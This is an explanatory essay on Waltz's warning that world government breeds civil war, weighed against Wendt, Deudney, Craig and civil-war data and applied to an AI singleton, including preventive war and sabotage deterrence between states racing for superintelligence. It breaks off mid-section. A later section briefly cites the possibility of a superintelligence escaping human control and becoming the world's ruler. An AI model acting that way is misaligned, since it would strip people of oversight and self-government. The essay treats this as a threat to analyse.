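# Kenneth Waltz's warning that world government breeds civil war, applied to an AI singleton

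## What did Waltz say about world government and civil war?

Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) was an American political scientist who founded structural realism, a theory that explains how states behave chiefly by the absence of any authority above them. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued against a very old proposal for ending war, a single government for the whole world. One of his reasons was that such a government might not end large-scale violence. Groups that used to fight each other as states would instead fight civil wars to control the central government or break away from it.

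The argument bears on the newer question of whether advanced AI could bring the whole world under one decision-maker, and what would happen if it did. Waltz did not write about that, and few authors have explicitly applied his argument to it, so any application is mostly inference. It should start from what he claimed, which differs between the two books.

In international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean disorder. Norway and Sweden live in anarchy with respect to each other, and their relations are peaceful. *Hierarchy* is an order in which some units have authority over others, as a government has over its citizens. A *world government* is any authority with binding power over all states, whether or not it resembles a state. A *world state* is a world government that also holds a global monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

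The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the wider term *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. It need not be monolithic and may contain any number of independent agents with their own goals. But a world government is not always a singleton. Bostrom's example is a government of Earth with independent space colonies within reach. Waltz worried about a world government that could not put down a rebellion, and by Bostrom's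 definition that would not be a singleton either.

### The argument of 1959

*Man, the State, and War* sorts explanations of war into three "images". In the first, war comes from human nature, as Augustine and Spinoza thought. In the second, it comes from the internal make-up of states; Woodrow Wilson believed that democracies are peaceful and autocracies aggressive. In the third, which Waltz takes from Rousseau, it comes from anarchy among states. Waltz thinks each image is incomplete without the others. A vain king or a greedy assembly may be the immediate cause of a particular war, but anarchy is the "permissive" cause, meaning that wars occur "because there is nothing to prevent them". In his analogy, a man robs a bank because he wants money, but if the police are weakened there will be more robberies, whatever individual robbers are thinking.

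Waltz accepts that if anarchy permits war, government is the obvious cure, but he thinks this remedy is "unattainable in practice", however "unassailable in logic". Individuals find life without government unbearable, he argues, but states have so far been able to bear life without a world government, so they do not face the same pressure to unite. Hobbes made much the same observation in 1651, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Waltz also argues that the amount of force needed to hold a society together varies with the heterogeneity of its parts, and that it is hard to think of a more heterogeneous society than all of humanity. He criticizes world federalists of his day, such as Robert Maynard Hutchins, for inferring that world government was possible because it was necessary. Waltz replies that we might die in the attempt, or succeed and end up "living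 a life worse than death".

In his one sentence on civil war, Waltz grants that world government would end international wars, "though with an ineffective world government there would no doubt be civil wars". He predicts civil war only under an ineffective world government.

Waltz is equally unimpressed by the claim that an effective world government would keep the peace. He compares it to saying that a society of perfect Christians would never know violent conflict, and calls such statements "as trivial as they are true". Anyone who calls a government effective has already assumed that it stops people from making war on each other. The useful question is how a world government could become effective and remain so, and the 1959 book says little about that beyond the remark about heterogeneity.

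The same charge of triviality applies to singletons, though this is an inference, since Bostrom does not discuss Waltz. If a singleton can by definition prevent internal threats, no civil war will bring one down. But the definition does not show whether any actual world order, with or without AI, could acquire that ability and keep it.

Waltz also observes in the book that when an effect has several causes, removing one of them does not permanently remove the effect. He directs this argument at people who hope to end war by improving human beings or states. It applies equally to people who would change only the international system, because ambition, fear and bad institutions would remain after anarchy was abolished.

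### The warning of 1979

The warning people usually have in mind when they cite Waltz on this subject is a stronger one from *Theory of International Politics* (pp. 111–112), not the 1959 book. In a passage on what he calls the virtues of anarchy, he writes that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". Unlike in the 1959 book, he does not soften the claim with the word "ineffective", and he gives an argument for it.

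Waltz argues that any organisation has at least two aims, to get something done and to keep itself in existence, and that much of its activity serves the second. Its leaders usually rise because they are good at holding a group together, and seldom because they understand the problem the group exists to solve. A world government would therefore have interests of its own, rather than being a neutral device for settling disputes. It would spend effort and sometimes force on protecting those interests, as national governments do when a region rebels.

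Waltz also argues that the centre would be weak. To manage the affairs of nations, a world government would at the very least have to control their armed forces. But little holds states together, and a new central authority could not raise the means to unite them and keep them united. The defection of a few large members would wreck it. Waltz writes that the "prospect" of world government invites preparations for war, which means they begin before the government exists, presumably because each state expects to have to fight for the centre or against it soon.

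A weak centre cannot hold the parts together, but Waltz argues that strengthening it creates a different problem. States will not hand over their powers to an agency that cannot protect them. The more powerful the members are, and the more they threaten each other, the more power the centre needs to protect them. But the more power it has, the more reason its members have to fight for control of it.

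This central part of the argument is incomplete. If a group would gain V by capturing the centre and has a probability p of succeeding, it has reason to fight when p × V is greater than the cost of fighting. Waltz says that V rises with the centre's power. He leaves out p, which ought to fall because a stronger government is harder to overthrow, and the cost of fighting, which ought to rise. Whether a stronger centre leads to more fighting or less depends on which of these changes fastest, and Waltz doesn't establish this in the passage. National governments suggest that there is no general answer, since many are overwhelmingly strong compared with any group of their citizens, and people compete to control them through elections. The omission matters less for people already inside the government. A general who commands the capital's garrison may not find a powerful state any harder to seize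 than a weak one.

Waltz also thinks that fights over a government are worse in kind than fights between states. States at war fight over gains and losses, and when they tire of it they can settle for a minimum agreement that lets both go on existing separately. Rebels dispute the government's right to rule, which is much harder to compromise on. Waltz illustrates this with a story from Milovan Djilas, the Yugoslav communist who later became a dissident. Djilas recalled that in wartime conversations he and many Russian soldiers came to believe that human struggles would reach their ultimate bitterness if everyone lived under the same social system, because rival sects would then be ready to destroy the human race for the sake of its greater happiness. The story is evidence only of what he and those soldiers believed, and it is about ideology, so it doesn't support the claim about the centre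 as a prize.

Finally, Waltz argues that states, like people, are insecure to the extent that they are free, and that an organisation with authority over them may make them safer as it makes them less free. This fits a little awkwardly with his prediction of civil war, because a world government that provides security by reducing freedom is effective by his 1959 standards. The passage therefore contains two complaints, that a world government would bring civil war if it failed and would take away its members' independence if it succeeded.

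Readers tend to merge Waltz's warning about civil war with the fear of tyranny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Waltz as worried about an inescapable tyranny, opposition to which might produce endless civil wars. This is closer to Kant's fear that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls, following Kant two centuries later, kept the outcomes separate, writing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. In Waltz's own argument, civil war can arise without tyranny, either because the centre is too weak to hold its members or because it is so powerful that they fight to control it.

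### What the record of civil wars can show

Eight pages before the warning, Waltz offers historical evidence that governments and mass violence go together. He uses it for a different purpose, to argue that violence cannot distinguish international politics from domestic politics, since both have plenty of it. He calls his list of examples haphazard. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which began in 1851 and lasted thirteen years, killed as many as 20 million people by the highest estimates. The American Civil War killed some 600,000. Forced collectivisation and Stalin's purges killed five million Russians, and Hitler murdered six million Jews. In Colombia, civil strife killed 200,000 people between 1948 and 1957.

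Waltz's list is enough to refute the idea that having a government protects people from mass killing, and the Taiping Rebellion alone would do that. The list is little help in showing that a world government would be as bloody as a world of states. Waltz picked these cases because they were terrible, so he leaves out the long peaceful stretches that many people have enjoyed under governments. He also remarks that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place within states, but that century ends just before the First World War.

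The cases also illustrate different dangers. The Taiping rebels wanted to replace a dynasty, the American South wanted to leave a union, and Colombia's parties fought over who should rule. Those cases fit Waltz's 1979 argument well. Stalin's victims were mostly people he already controlled, so their deaths support the fear of tyranny instead. Most of Hitler's victims came under his power only because he had invaded their countries, so that case counts against anarchy at least as much as against government.

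*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) counts 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.33 million battle deaths, and roughly 127 civil wars, with at least 16.2 million dead. The fivefold difference is large, though the figures are not quite comparable because the civil war figure includes everyone who died as a direct result of the conflict and the interstate figure includes only deaths in battle. The median interstate war lasted not quite three months and the median civil war about six years, as one would expect if Waltz were right that disputes over rightful rule are harder to settle. Fearon and Laitin's explanation of civil war, however, puts more weight on guerrilla tactics, which let a small band survive for years against a much larger army.

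The newest figures are less favourable to Waltz. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in a series that starts in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, also a record, and 57 were within states. But the war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 per cent of the roughly 153,000 battle deaths that Rustad (2026) reports for these conflicts in *Conflict Trends*. Adding massacres of civilians and fighting between non-state groups raises the total to about 244,600 and lowers the Russia–Ukraine share to some 39 per cent, largely because of the killing in Sudan's civil war. Which kind of violence looks worse therefore depends on the year and on what one counts, and Waltz himself says that the answer varies with time and place.

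None of these numbers is a rate. Nearly everyone lives under some government, and a civil war could start in any of well over a hundred countries, so it is unsurprising that civil wars outnumber wars between countries. Learning whether a common government makes violence more or less likely would require comparing similar groups with and without a shared government, and no such comparison exists for the world as a whole.

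### Diversity or weak government?

Waltz's claim about heterogeneity is easier to test. Fearon and Laitin studied what predicted the outbreak of civil war in a given year across 161 countries. Their main measure of ethnic diversity was the probability that two randomly chosen people in a country belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. More diverse countries had more civil war, but the relationship disappeared after controlling for income per person.

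Income still predicts civil war. With everything else at the median, a country's chance of a civil war breaking out within a decade was 18 per cent at the tenth percentile of income, 11 per cent at the median and 1 per cent at the ninetieth percentile. Fearon and Laitin interpret income mainly as a sign of how far a state's police, army and administration reach. Rebels usually start out few and weak, and survive only if the government cannot find them. Poverty also makes rebels cheaper to recruit, and the data do not cleanly separate the two explanations.

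This weakens Waltz's claim but doesn't quite refute it. He said that more heterogeneous societies need more force to hold them together. If so, among states with similar means of coercion, the more diverse ones should have more civil wars. They don't, assuming income is a good measure of those means. But diversity might still lead to civil war indirectly, by keeping countries poor or their governments weak, a possibility that Fearon and Laitin leave open.

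The evidence much better supports the other half of Waltz's 1959 sentence, the word "ineffective". Weak governments do get civil wars, and so do new ones. The odds of an outbreak were more than five times higher in a state's first two years of independence than in other years. Large populations also raise the risk, from 6.4 per cent a decade for a country the size of Botswana to 16.4 per cent for one the size of Iran. A world government would be new and would govern more people than any government ever has. But its rebels would have no foreign state to arm or shelter them, and Fearon and Laitin count such help among the conditions that favour insurgency. Applying these findings to a world government means extrapolating far beyond any case in the data. Even the effect of population size comes from comparing countries with each other, and Fearon and Laitin found no sign that a country's risk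 rises as its own population grows.

Some evidence also supports the idea of the centre as a prize. In Fearon and Laitin's study, deriving at least a third of export revenue from oil and other fuels roughly doubled a country's risk of civil war. They suggest that oil money makes control of the state more valuable, which is Waltz's mechanism, but also that it lets rulers get by with a weaker administration. Their result doesn't show how much each contributes.

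Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) address the question more directly, because they look at who holds power. They agree that diverse societies are not more prone to conflict as such. Armed rebellion is more likely where the state shuts large parts of the population out of power on ethnic grounds, and secession is more likely in incohesive states with a short history of direct rule from the centre. In later work described by the political science blog Good Authority, the same researchers treat the state as an institution that particular ethnic communities capture to different degrees, and ethnic wars as the result of rival claims to it. On this view, which is more specific than Waltz's, the power of the centre matters less than whether people have a share in it.

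Exclusion may be a consequence of war as well as a cause. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces events in 15 civil wars since the end of the Cold War. In nine, groups mobilised over their exclusion and war followed. In the other six, earlier fighting had produced the exclusion. Where grievances led to war, governments had either repressed people indiscriminately or wavered between concessions and refusal. Both responses were typical of states too weak to act more consistently.

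Wimmer and colleagues also found that the risk of violent infighting rises when many competing elites share power in a segmented state. It is hard to see how a world government could avoid being such a state, so giving every major group a place at the centre might not prevent civil war.

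## What do Wendt and Deudney answer?

Waltz doubted that states could build a world government, and expected them to fight over it if they tried. Two later international relations theorists disagree with him for different reasons. Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will come about whether or not anyone intends it, and that it would be stable. Daniel Deudney thinks the world needs a government but could have one without building a state, which would leave much less central power to fight over.

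### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. Apart from its monopoly on legitimate force, it could look very different from today's states. Countries might keep their own armies and local politics, and the world state would not need a single leader, as long as some procedure produced binding decisions about the use of force. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

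The process is partly driven by a desire for recognition, an idea Wendt takes from Hegel. To recognise people is to accept that they count, so that there are limits on how one may treat them. Slaves and enemies are not recognised in this way. People want recognition for themselves and for the groups they belong to, and Wendt treats this desire as being as important as the desire for physical safety, since some people will die for it. An order that recognises some people and not others is therefore unstable in the long run. Holding down the people it leaves out takes a lot of effort and resources, and Hegel thought that recognition forced out of a slave was worth little even to the master.

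The rest comes from military technology. States in anarchy cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they arm, and because a technical lead may win a war, their weapons become more destructive over time. Wendt doesn't think fear of these weapons would be enough by itself. He accepts the philosopher Gregory Kavka's point that nuclear states able to deter each other may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

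Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem left by the one before:

1. *A system of states.* No state recognises any other, and all treat each other as enemies without rights. A much stronger state conquers its neighbours. Evenly matched states wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. *A society of states.* States respect each other's sovereignty and no longer try to destroy each other, but they still fight limited wars for territory or other gains. As these wars become more costly, people grow less willing to die in them and press their leaders to stop.
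3. *World society.* States settle their disputes without violence, and recognition now extends to foreigners as individuals. But no state has a duty to help another, so a country that turns aggressive after a revolution can pick off its neighbours.
4. *Collective security.* States treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Each is still sovereign, however, and may leave, rearm and decide that outsiders no longer count.
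5. *A world state.* States surrender the right to make war on their own account to an authority that can enforce everyone's recognition.

The order of Wendt's stages is logical more than historical, and he allows that the world may skip stages or slide back. He admits that the great powers are the main obstacle, because they have the most to lose. He expects them to give way eventually as destructive weapons spread to small states and terrorist groups, and as smaller states federate to balance against the great powers.

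Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. There are now about 200. This consolidation gives little support to the claim about recognition, because much of it came through conquest, as Wendt himself notes. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt counts this as support too, arguing that colonised peoples were fighting for recognition and could join a larger union willingly only once they had it. That may be true, but a theory that treats both mergers and break-ups as progress is hard to test.

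### Would a world state have civil wars?

Wendt does not address Waltz's warning about civil war, but he discusses several ways a world state might fail. He argues that it could prevent secession, which no form of anarchy can do. But he does not rely on force for long-run stability, since it has failed to keep some existing states from breaking up.

Wendt also accepts that a world state could be despotic if it had a monopoly on force and did not recognise its members as equals. He calls this an empire and expects its subjects to try to break away. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, he writes, the conquered peoples would either have revolted or won recognition. He therefore predicts large-scale violence under this kind of world state, but unlike Waltz he thinks one that recognised its members as equals could avoid it.

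Wendt thinks despotism would be unlikely in a world state that recognised everyone equally. Citizens would be very distant from their rulers, but large democracies already have that problem. An outside shock could still bring the state down, but he finds nothing inside it that would inevitably do so. Any remaining violence would be "crime" and would not offer a stable alternative to the world state.

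If groups fight mainly for standing, a group whose standing is secure has less to gain from capturing the government. This may answer Waltz's claim that a powerful centre is a prize. It fits well with Wimmer and colleagues' finding that rebellion is more likely where the state shuts ethnic groups out of power. But they also find that elites who share power in a segmented state are prone to violent infighting, which doesn't fit the argument.

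Wendt's answer has several gaps. Groups fight over money and land as well as recognition, but Wendt discusses conflicts over distribution only in a footnote, where he says they may complicate and delay a world state. He also says that some demands for recognition have no natural limit, such as the demand to be respected as a great power or as God's chosen people, and that a group might treat a refusal as grounds for secession. He expects enforceable law to keep these struggles peaceful. But that assumes an effective world government, and Waltz objected in 1959 that anyone who assumes this has assumed the conclusion.

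The remaining violence could also be large, even if it is called crime. The Union regarded the Confederates as rebels, but that did not make the American Civil War less deadly. If the members of a world state kept their own armies, a discontented member would also have the means to fight.

Wendt recognizes the danger from armed insiders. He asks, against Hobbes, what would protect a sovereign's soldiers and police from each other, since they are armed and answer to no higher power. His answer is that people who come to think of themselves as one "we" will not behave like Hobbes's self-interested individuals. Much of his case for a peaceful world state therefore depends on a feeling of common identity that, he says, is still far weaker globally than regionally.

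Wendt concedes that belief in an inevitable world state could encourage people to cooperate with it, but could also serve to justify war against those who resist. This brings him close to Waltz, who expected states to arm themselves if they saw a world state coming.

### Shannon's objection

Wendt is a founder of constructivism, which holds that the interests and enmities of states depend on shared ideas that people can change. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory that a world state is inevitable both neglects human agency and relies on it. If people make world politics through their choices, Shannon argues, scholars should ask what conditions and choices could make a world state possible, and talk of inevitability distracts them from that question.

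Shannon and Wendt (2005) debate whether explaining events by the end-state they lead to "conceptually denies" agency. Wendt replies that this way of thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, gives them hope of a world state, and supports the belief that collectives can decide their own fate as individuals can. He had already argued in 2003 that many routes lead to a world state and that human choices determine which one the world takes.

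The reply shows that choices matter along the way, but it doesn't show why every set of choices should lead to a world state. Wendt also uses "inevitable" in a weaker sense than readers might expect, because he exempts shocks from outside the system, such as an asteroid impact or a plague. A general nuclear war would be harder to exempt, because it would result from the same arms competition that is supposed to drive the process. Even if Wendt is right that a world state will come, human choices will determine whether it comes by treaty or after a series of terrible wars, and that is most of what Waltz was worried about.

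### Deudney: a government without a state

Deudney set out his position in *Bounding Power* (2007) and summarised the argument in three steps in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), an interview with the political theorist Luis Cabrera. The argument begins with the claim that nuclear weapons have made people everywhere so vulnerable to each other that the world will either suffer a catastrophic war or leave anarchy for some form of authoritative government.

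Nuclear weapons also block the way states usually formed in the past, when one group became militarily dominant and subdued the others in its area. They make it easier to destroy a rival but much harder to conquer one, because even a losing state may be able to devastate the winner. States also used to form to resist a common enemy, but humanity as a whole has none. Deudney thinks climate change and similar dangers are poor substitutes because they come largely from the unintended effects of what everyone does.

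Deudney expects that the great inequalities of power that conquest requires will not return on Earth, but advanced AI might bring them back. He himself makes an exception for a state that controlled the space around the Earth and could fire down from it, since that state would in effect rule the world. Rival colonies in space could also give the Earth the outside enemy it now lacks and push it into a very hierarchical government. He regards both possibilities as reasons not to expand into space.

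Finally, a world government need not be a world state. Deudney expects states to leave anarchy through mutual restraints that gradually gain more authority, while they reduce their nuclear forces and make them slower to use. He calls such an order a *negarchy*, which is neither anarchy nor hierarchy because its members restrain each other and nobody rules them.

One of his proposals, as Cabrera describes it, shows how this might work. A global agency would hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons, and would release them only under certain conditions. Neither a state nor the agency could launch the state's missiles alone, so the state would no longer be free to act as it liked, and the agency would have no arsenal it could use to give orders. The agency would therefore have real authority over nuclear weapons without being anything like a government with an army.

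This denies a premise that Waltz's 1979 argument depends on. Waltz recognised only two kinds of political order, anarchy and hierarchy. He granted that real societies mix them, but did not count the mixtures as a third kind. If he is right, leaving anarchy means creating a ruler, and his dilemma about weak and strong centres follows. Deudney's agency is strong in only one respect. A group that seized it could block launches, a power worth far less than command of a world army.

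Control of the agency would still be worth something, because whoever held it could release the codes to a friendly state and withhold them from that state's enemies, who would then be unable to retaliate. The scheme also has to deal with a state that secretly builds weapons with codes of its own. Unless some body can stop that state, the world is still in anarchy on the point that matters most. Such a body would need inspectors and probably soldiers, and would begin to look like the centre Waltz described. Wendt similarly expects any order without a monopoly of force to be transitional, because it cannot hold a great power to account when that power turns to violence.

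### Can nuclear deterrence make anarchy tolerable?

All this would be unnecessary if states could live safely with nuclear weapons, as Waltz came to believe. Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2018) describes him as holding that nuclear deterrence is essentially the perfect form of defence, because any nuclear state can make an attack on itself suicidal. In his view, a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war, so he criticised efforts to stop the weapons spreading. This strengthens his 1959 argument that states, unlike individuals, can bear to live without a government over them.

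Deudney thinks deterrence will eventually fail. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), he lists reasons to think nuclear war is more likely than people once supposed. Newer evidence suggests that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than earlier accounts claimed, and that luck played a large part in the outcome. There have been accidents with the weapons and with the systems that control them. Leaders reason badly under stress. Terrorists or other groups might get a bomb, in which case there may be nobody to deter. A large war would also do more harm than early strategists knew, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years.

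In the interview, Deudney adds that deterrence depends on particular technologies. Submarines can survive a surprise attack because the sea hides them, but in 2016 he saw growing signs that better computing and cheap underwater drones were ending that protection. Missiles also leave very little time to decide, and he argued in 1983 that this would tempt states to hand the decision to automatic systems.

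No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This fits Waltz's view, but it fits a small yearly risk of nuclear war almost as well. If that risk were 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of getting through the past 81 years without a nuclear war. The same risk would make one more likely than not within the next 70 years. The record therefore can't settle the dispute. It does put the burden on Waltz, because he is right only if deterrence works more or less for ever, and a single failure would be enough to support Deudney's argument.

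A failure might not produce a world government, however. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could help unite the world. Deudney once hoped for something similar, but by 2016 he thought such a war might instead set off a long period of more arms racing and nuclear use.

### Craig's criticism

Craig, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, agrees with Deudney that anarchy and nuclear weapons are a fatal combination. But he thinks Deudney's alternative would amount to American dominance, and that nuclear powers such as Russia and China would therefore refuse it. Someone would have to inspect every country, disarm those that cheated and staff the new institutions, and Craig thinks only the United States could lead this work. Deudney has also written, with John Ikenberry, in favour of using American power to spread liberal democracy, which would be unlikely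 to reassure Russia or China.

Craig's main historical example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs until a full inspection system was in place, and no member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed action against a violator. Stalin saw this as a plan for American supremacy and would not consider it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were distrustful too, and thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be good enough.

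Craig argues that if Russia and China stayed out of a new scheme, its members would have to remain heavily armed against them, much as in the world of today. If the United States forced them in, the result would be an American world state. He concludes that only a true world state, created by compromise among the great powers, could remove the danger.

Deudney does not seem to have answered Craig in print, though his other work suggests a reply. He regards existing arms control as an early form of the order he wants, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of it while they were rivals with opposed political systems. In 2016 he also described the United States as a major obstacle to reform of the world order, which is hard to reconcile with wanting it to run the world. But the arms control treaties limited arsenals without abolishing them, and by 2024 Deudney himself described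 their achievements as unravelling.

Craig's point about American control seems weaker than his point about cheating. The nuclear powers could jointly staff an agency that held launch codes, so that none of them dominated it, but they would still have to trust that nobody had a hidden bomb. That problem is at least as bad for Craig's own proposal, under which every country would give up all its nuclear weapons to a world state. Countries would also have to hope that the state did not become a tyranny. Craig accepts that the fear of tyranny is justified but offers no design that would remove it.

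### Likely, stable, desirable?

Waltz thinks a world government is unlikely, prone to civil war if it is weak, and a threat to freedom if it is strong. Wendt thinks a world state will arrive unless some outside shock prevents it, will last if it recognises everyone equally, and is a minimum condition for a just world. Deudney thinks some form of world government is necessary for security but far from certain, and would want it only if it were not a state. He has the least evidence on stability, because no negarchy has ever covered the world. His favourite precedent, the American tradition of dividing power that he calls the "Philadelphian system", did not prevent the Civil War.

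Wendt and Deudney disagree most about a world state that turned despotic. Wendt expects its subjects to break it up eventually. Deudney, in Craig's account, fears that they might never be able to escape it.

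## Would states fight to stop an AI singleton from forming?

Waltz's 1979 warning is about the prospect of world government, so it applies before any singleton exists. Suppose one state seems close to building *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals fear that ASI would give it a *decisive advantage*, a lead in power large enough to overcome all of them together. They could accept whatever place that state gives them in the new order, or attack while they still could win.

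### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *Man, the State, and War*, Waltz imagines a state that fears a rival's growth. It attacks because if it does not cut the rival "down a peg now", it may be unable to do so ten years later. This is *preventive war*, a war begun because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Waltz notes that anarchy creates the motive, since the attacker fears what its rival will later be free to do. He also recalls that after the Second World War some people wanted to drop the atomic bomb on the likely opponent before it could build one.

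War is costly, so some division of whatever the two states are fighting over should still leave both better off than war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traces their failure to make a deal to a *commitment problem*. The rising state would have to promise to be generous once it is strong, and under anarchy nobody can hold it to that promise. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

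In a hypothetical example, two states are evenly matched, and one is about to build a singleton. If the other fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, but it suffers war damage worth 20 per cent of what is at stake. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 per cent to it. If it waits, it expects a 5 per cent share under its rival's singleton, so it will fight unless its rival credibly promises it more than 30 per cent.

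The rival would like to make that promise. If it would lose as much from war as the other state, fighting is worth only 30 per cent to it too, so it would rather give away 40 per cent and keep 60. But once it has the singleton, it can cut the other state's share from 40 per cent to 5. The other state foresees this and attacks, although both would have preferred the deal. A world government could enforce agreements between states, but no higher authority could enforce a singleton's promises.

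The example assumes that the singleton is certain to appear. Suppose the threatened state would keep its present half if the rival's project failed, and the state puts the project's chance of success at *q*. Waiting is worth 50 − 45*q* per cent, so war is better than waiting only if *q* is above about 44 per cent. Even if the singleton is certain, war is worse than waiting once the damage to the state exceeds 45 per cent of what is at stake. A nuclear war could easily do more damage than that.

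Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

The early nuclear age gives the theory less support. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. But a Soviet or Chinese bomb did not threaten to put the United States under foreign rule, so the motive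 for war was weaker than it would be against a singleton.

### What a race would invite

*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that war is a significant risk in the period before one state develops ASI. Zweibelson had already written in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) that an AI singleton might free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one. In one of his scenarios, the United States, Israel and China are all close to success, and the first to finish either persuades the others to stop or strikes them.

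Zweibelson therefore adds that the leader might attack first to protect its lead, a danger the worked example leaves out. By Bostrom's definition, though, an AI is not yet a singleton if its rivals could still build another. Zweibelson describes possible outcomes but gives little reason to think one is more likely than another.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state racing for ASI may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn anarchy into hierarchy, and that an ASI beyond human control might itself become the "hierarch". This makes the promise problem worse for other states, because even a government that meant to keep its word might not be in charge.

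Rendall and colleagues are nevertheless unsure that states would fight a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to increase the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

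Of the reasons states might not fight, disbelief that AI could bring dominance seems the least likely to last. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and rivals who believe him will not regard American data centres as harmless.

A preventive war over ASI would be a war between sovereign states, so Waltz's phrase "world civil war" fits it only loosely. Such a war would support his view that the approach of a world government is dangerous. It would lend less support to the claim that governments breed civil war, because anarchy makes states' promises to each other worthless.

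In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger of war is a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. But if China understands it, China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid this only if China were unaware of the stakes, which contradicts the case for racing; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres; or if China thought it had a good chance of winning, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety.

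Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back whenever it thinks the other has more than about an 11 per cent chance of doing the same, so inspections could work even if they were quite imperfect.

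This result depends on leaders valuing a solo win at only 2. If they believed that they could win alone and control the result, they might value that at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the other side did, making this a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust does not help. Katzke and Futerman argue that war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home make winning much less attractive than it looks. That is plausible, but the leaders who decide may expect to hold the concentrated power themselves.

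### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to prevent a singleton. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its model training, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strike its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position because large projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They recommend that states state in advance how they would escalate, allow some transparency into data centres, and build them far from cities.

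This would preserve anarchy by ensuring that trying to end it is not worthwhile. A state also loses less through sabotage than through war, which makes its threat more believable but also makes it more tempted to act. In the earlier example, suppose that the threatened state loses 5 per cent of what is at stake by using sabotage, which halves the chance of a singleton. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state puts the chance of a singleton without it above about 22 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for war.

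The calculation leaves out retaliation, which is the main weakness of the proposal. A state whose data centres have been bombed may strike back rather than accept the attack as enforcement of a rule. Secret sabotage has a different problem. Karl Mueller, in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out that it is hard to deter attacks by threatening punishment if nobody can tell who carried them out. States would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is difficult because the same data centre can serve hospitals and armies. Still, a threat that stopped a project early would be much less dangerous than a war begun in panic when the project was almost complete.

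### Could ASI make conquest possible again?

The incentive to attack is strong only if ASI would let one state dominate the rest. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons closed the route of conquest, and ASI could reopen it only by stopping a defeated state from devastating the winner.

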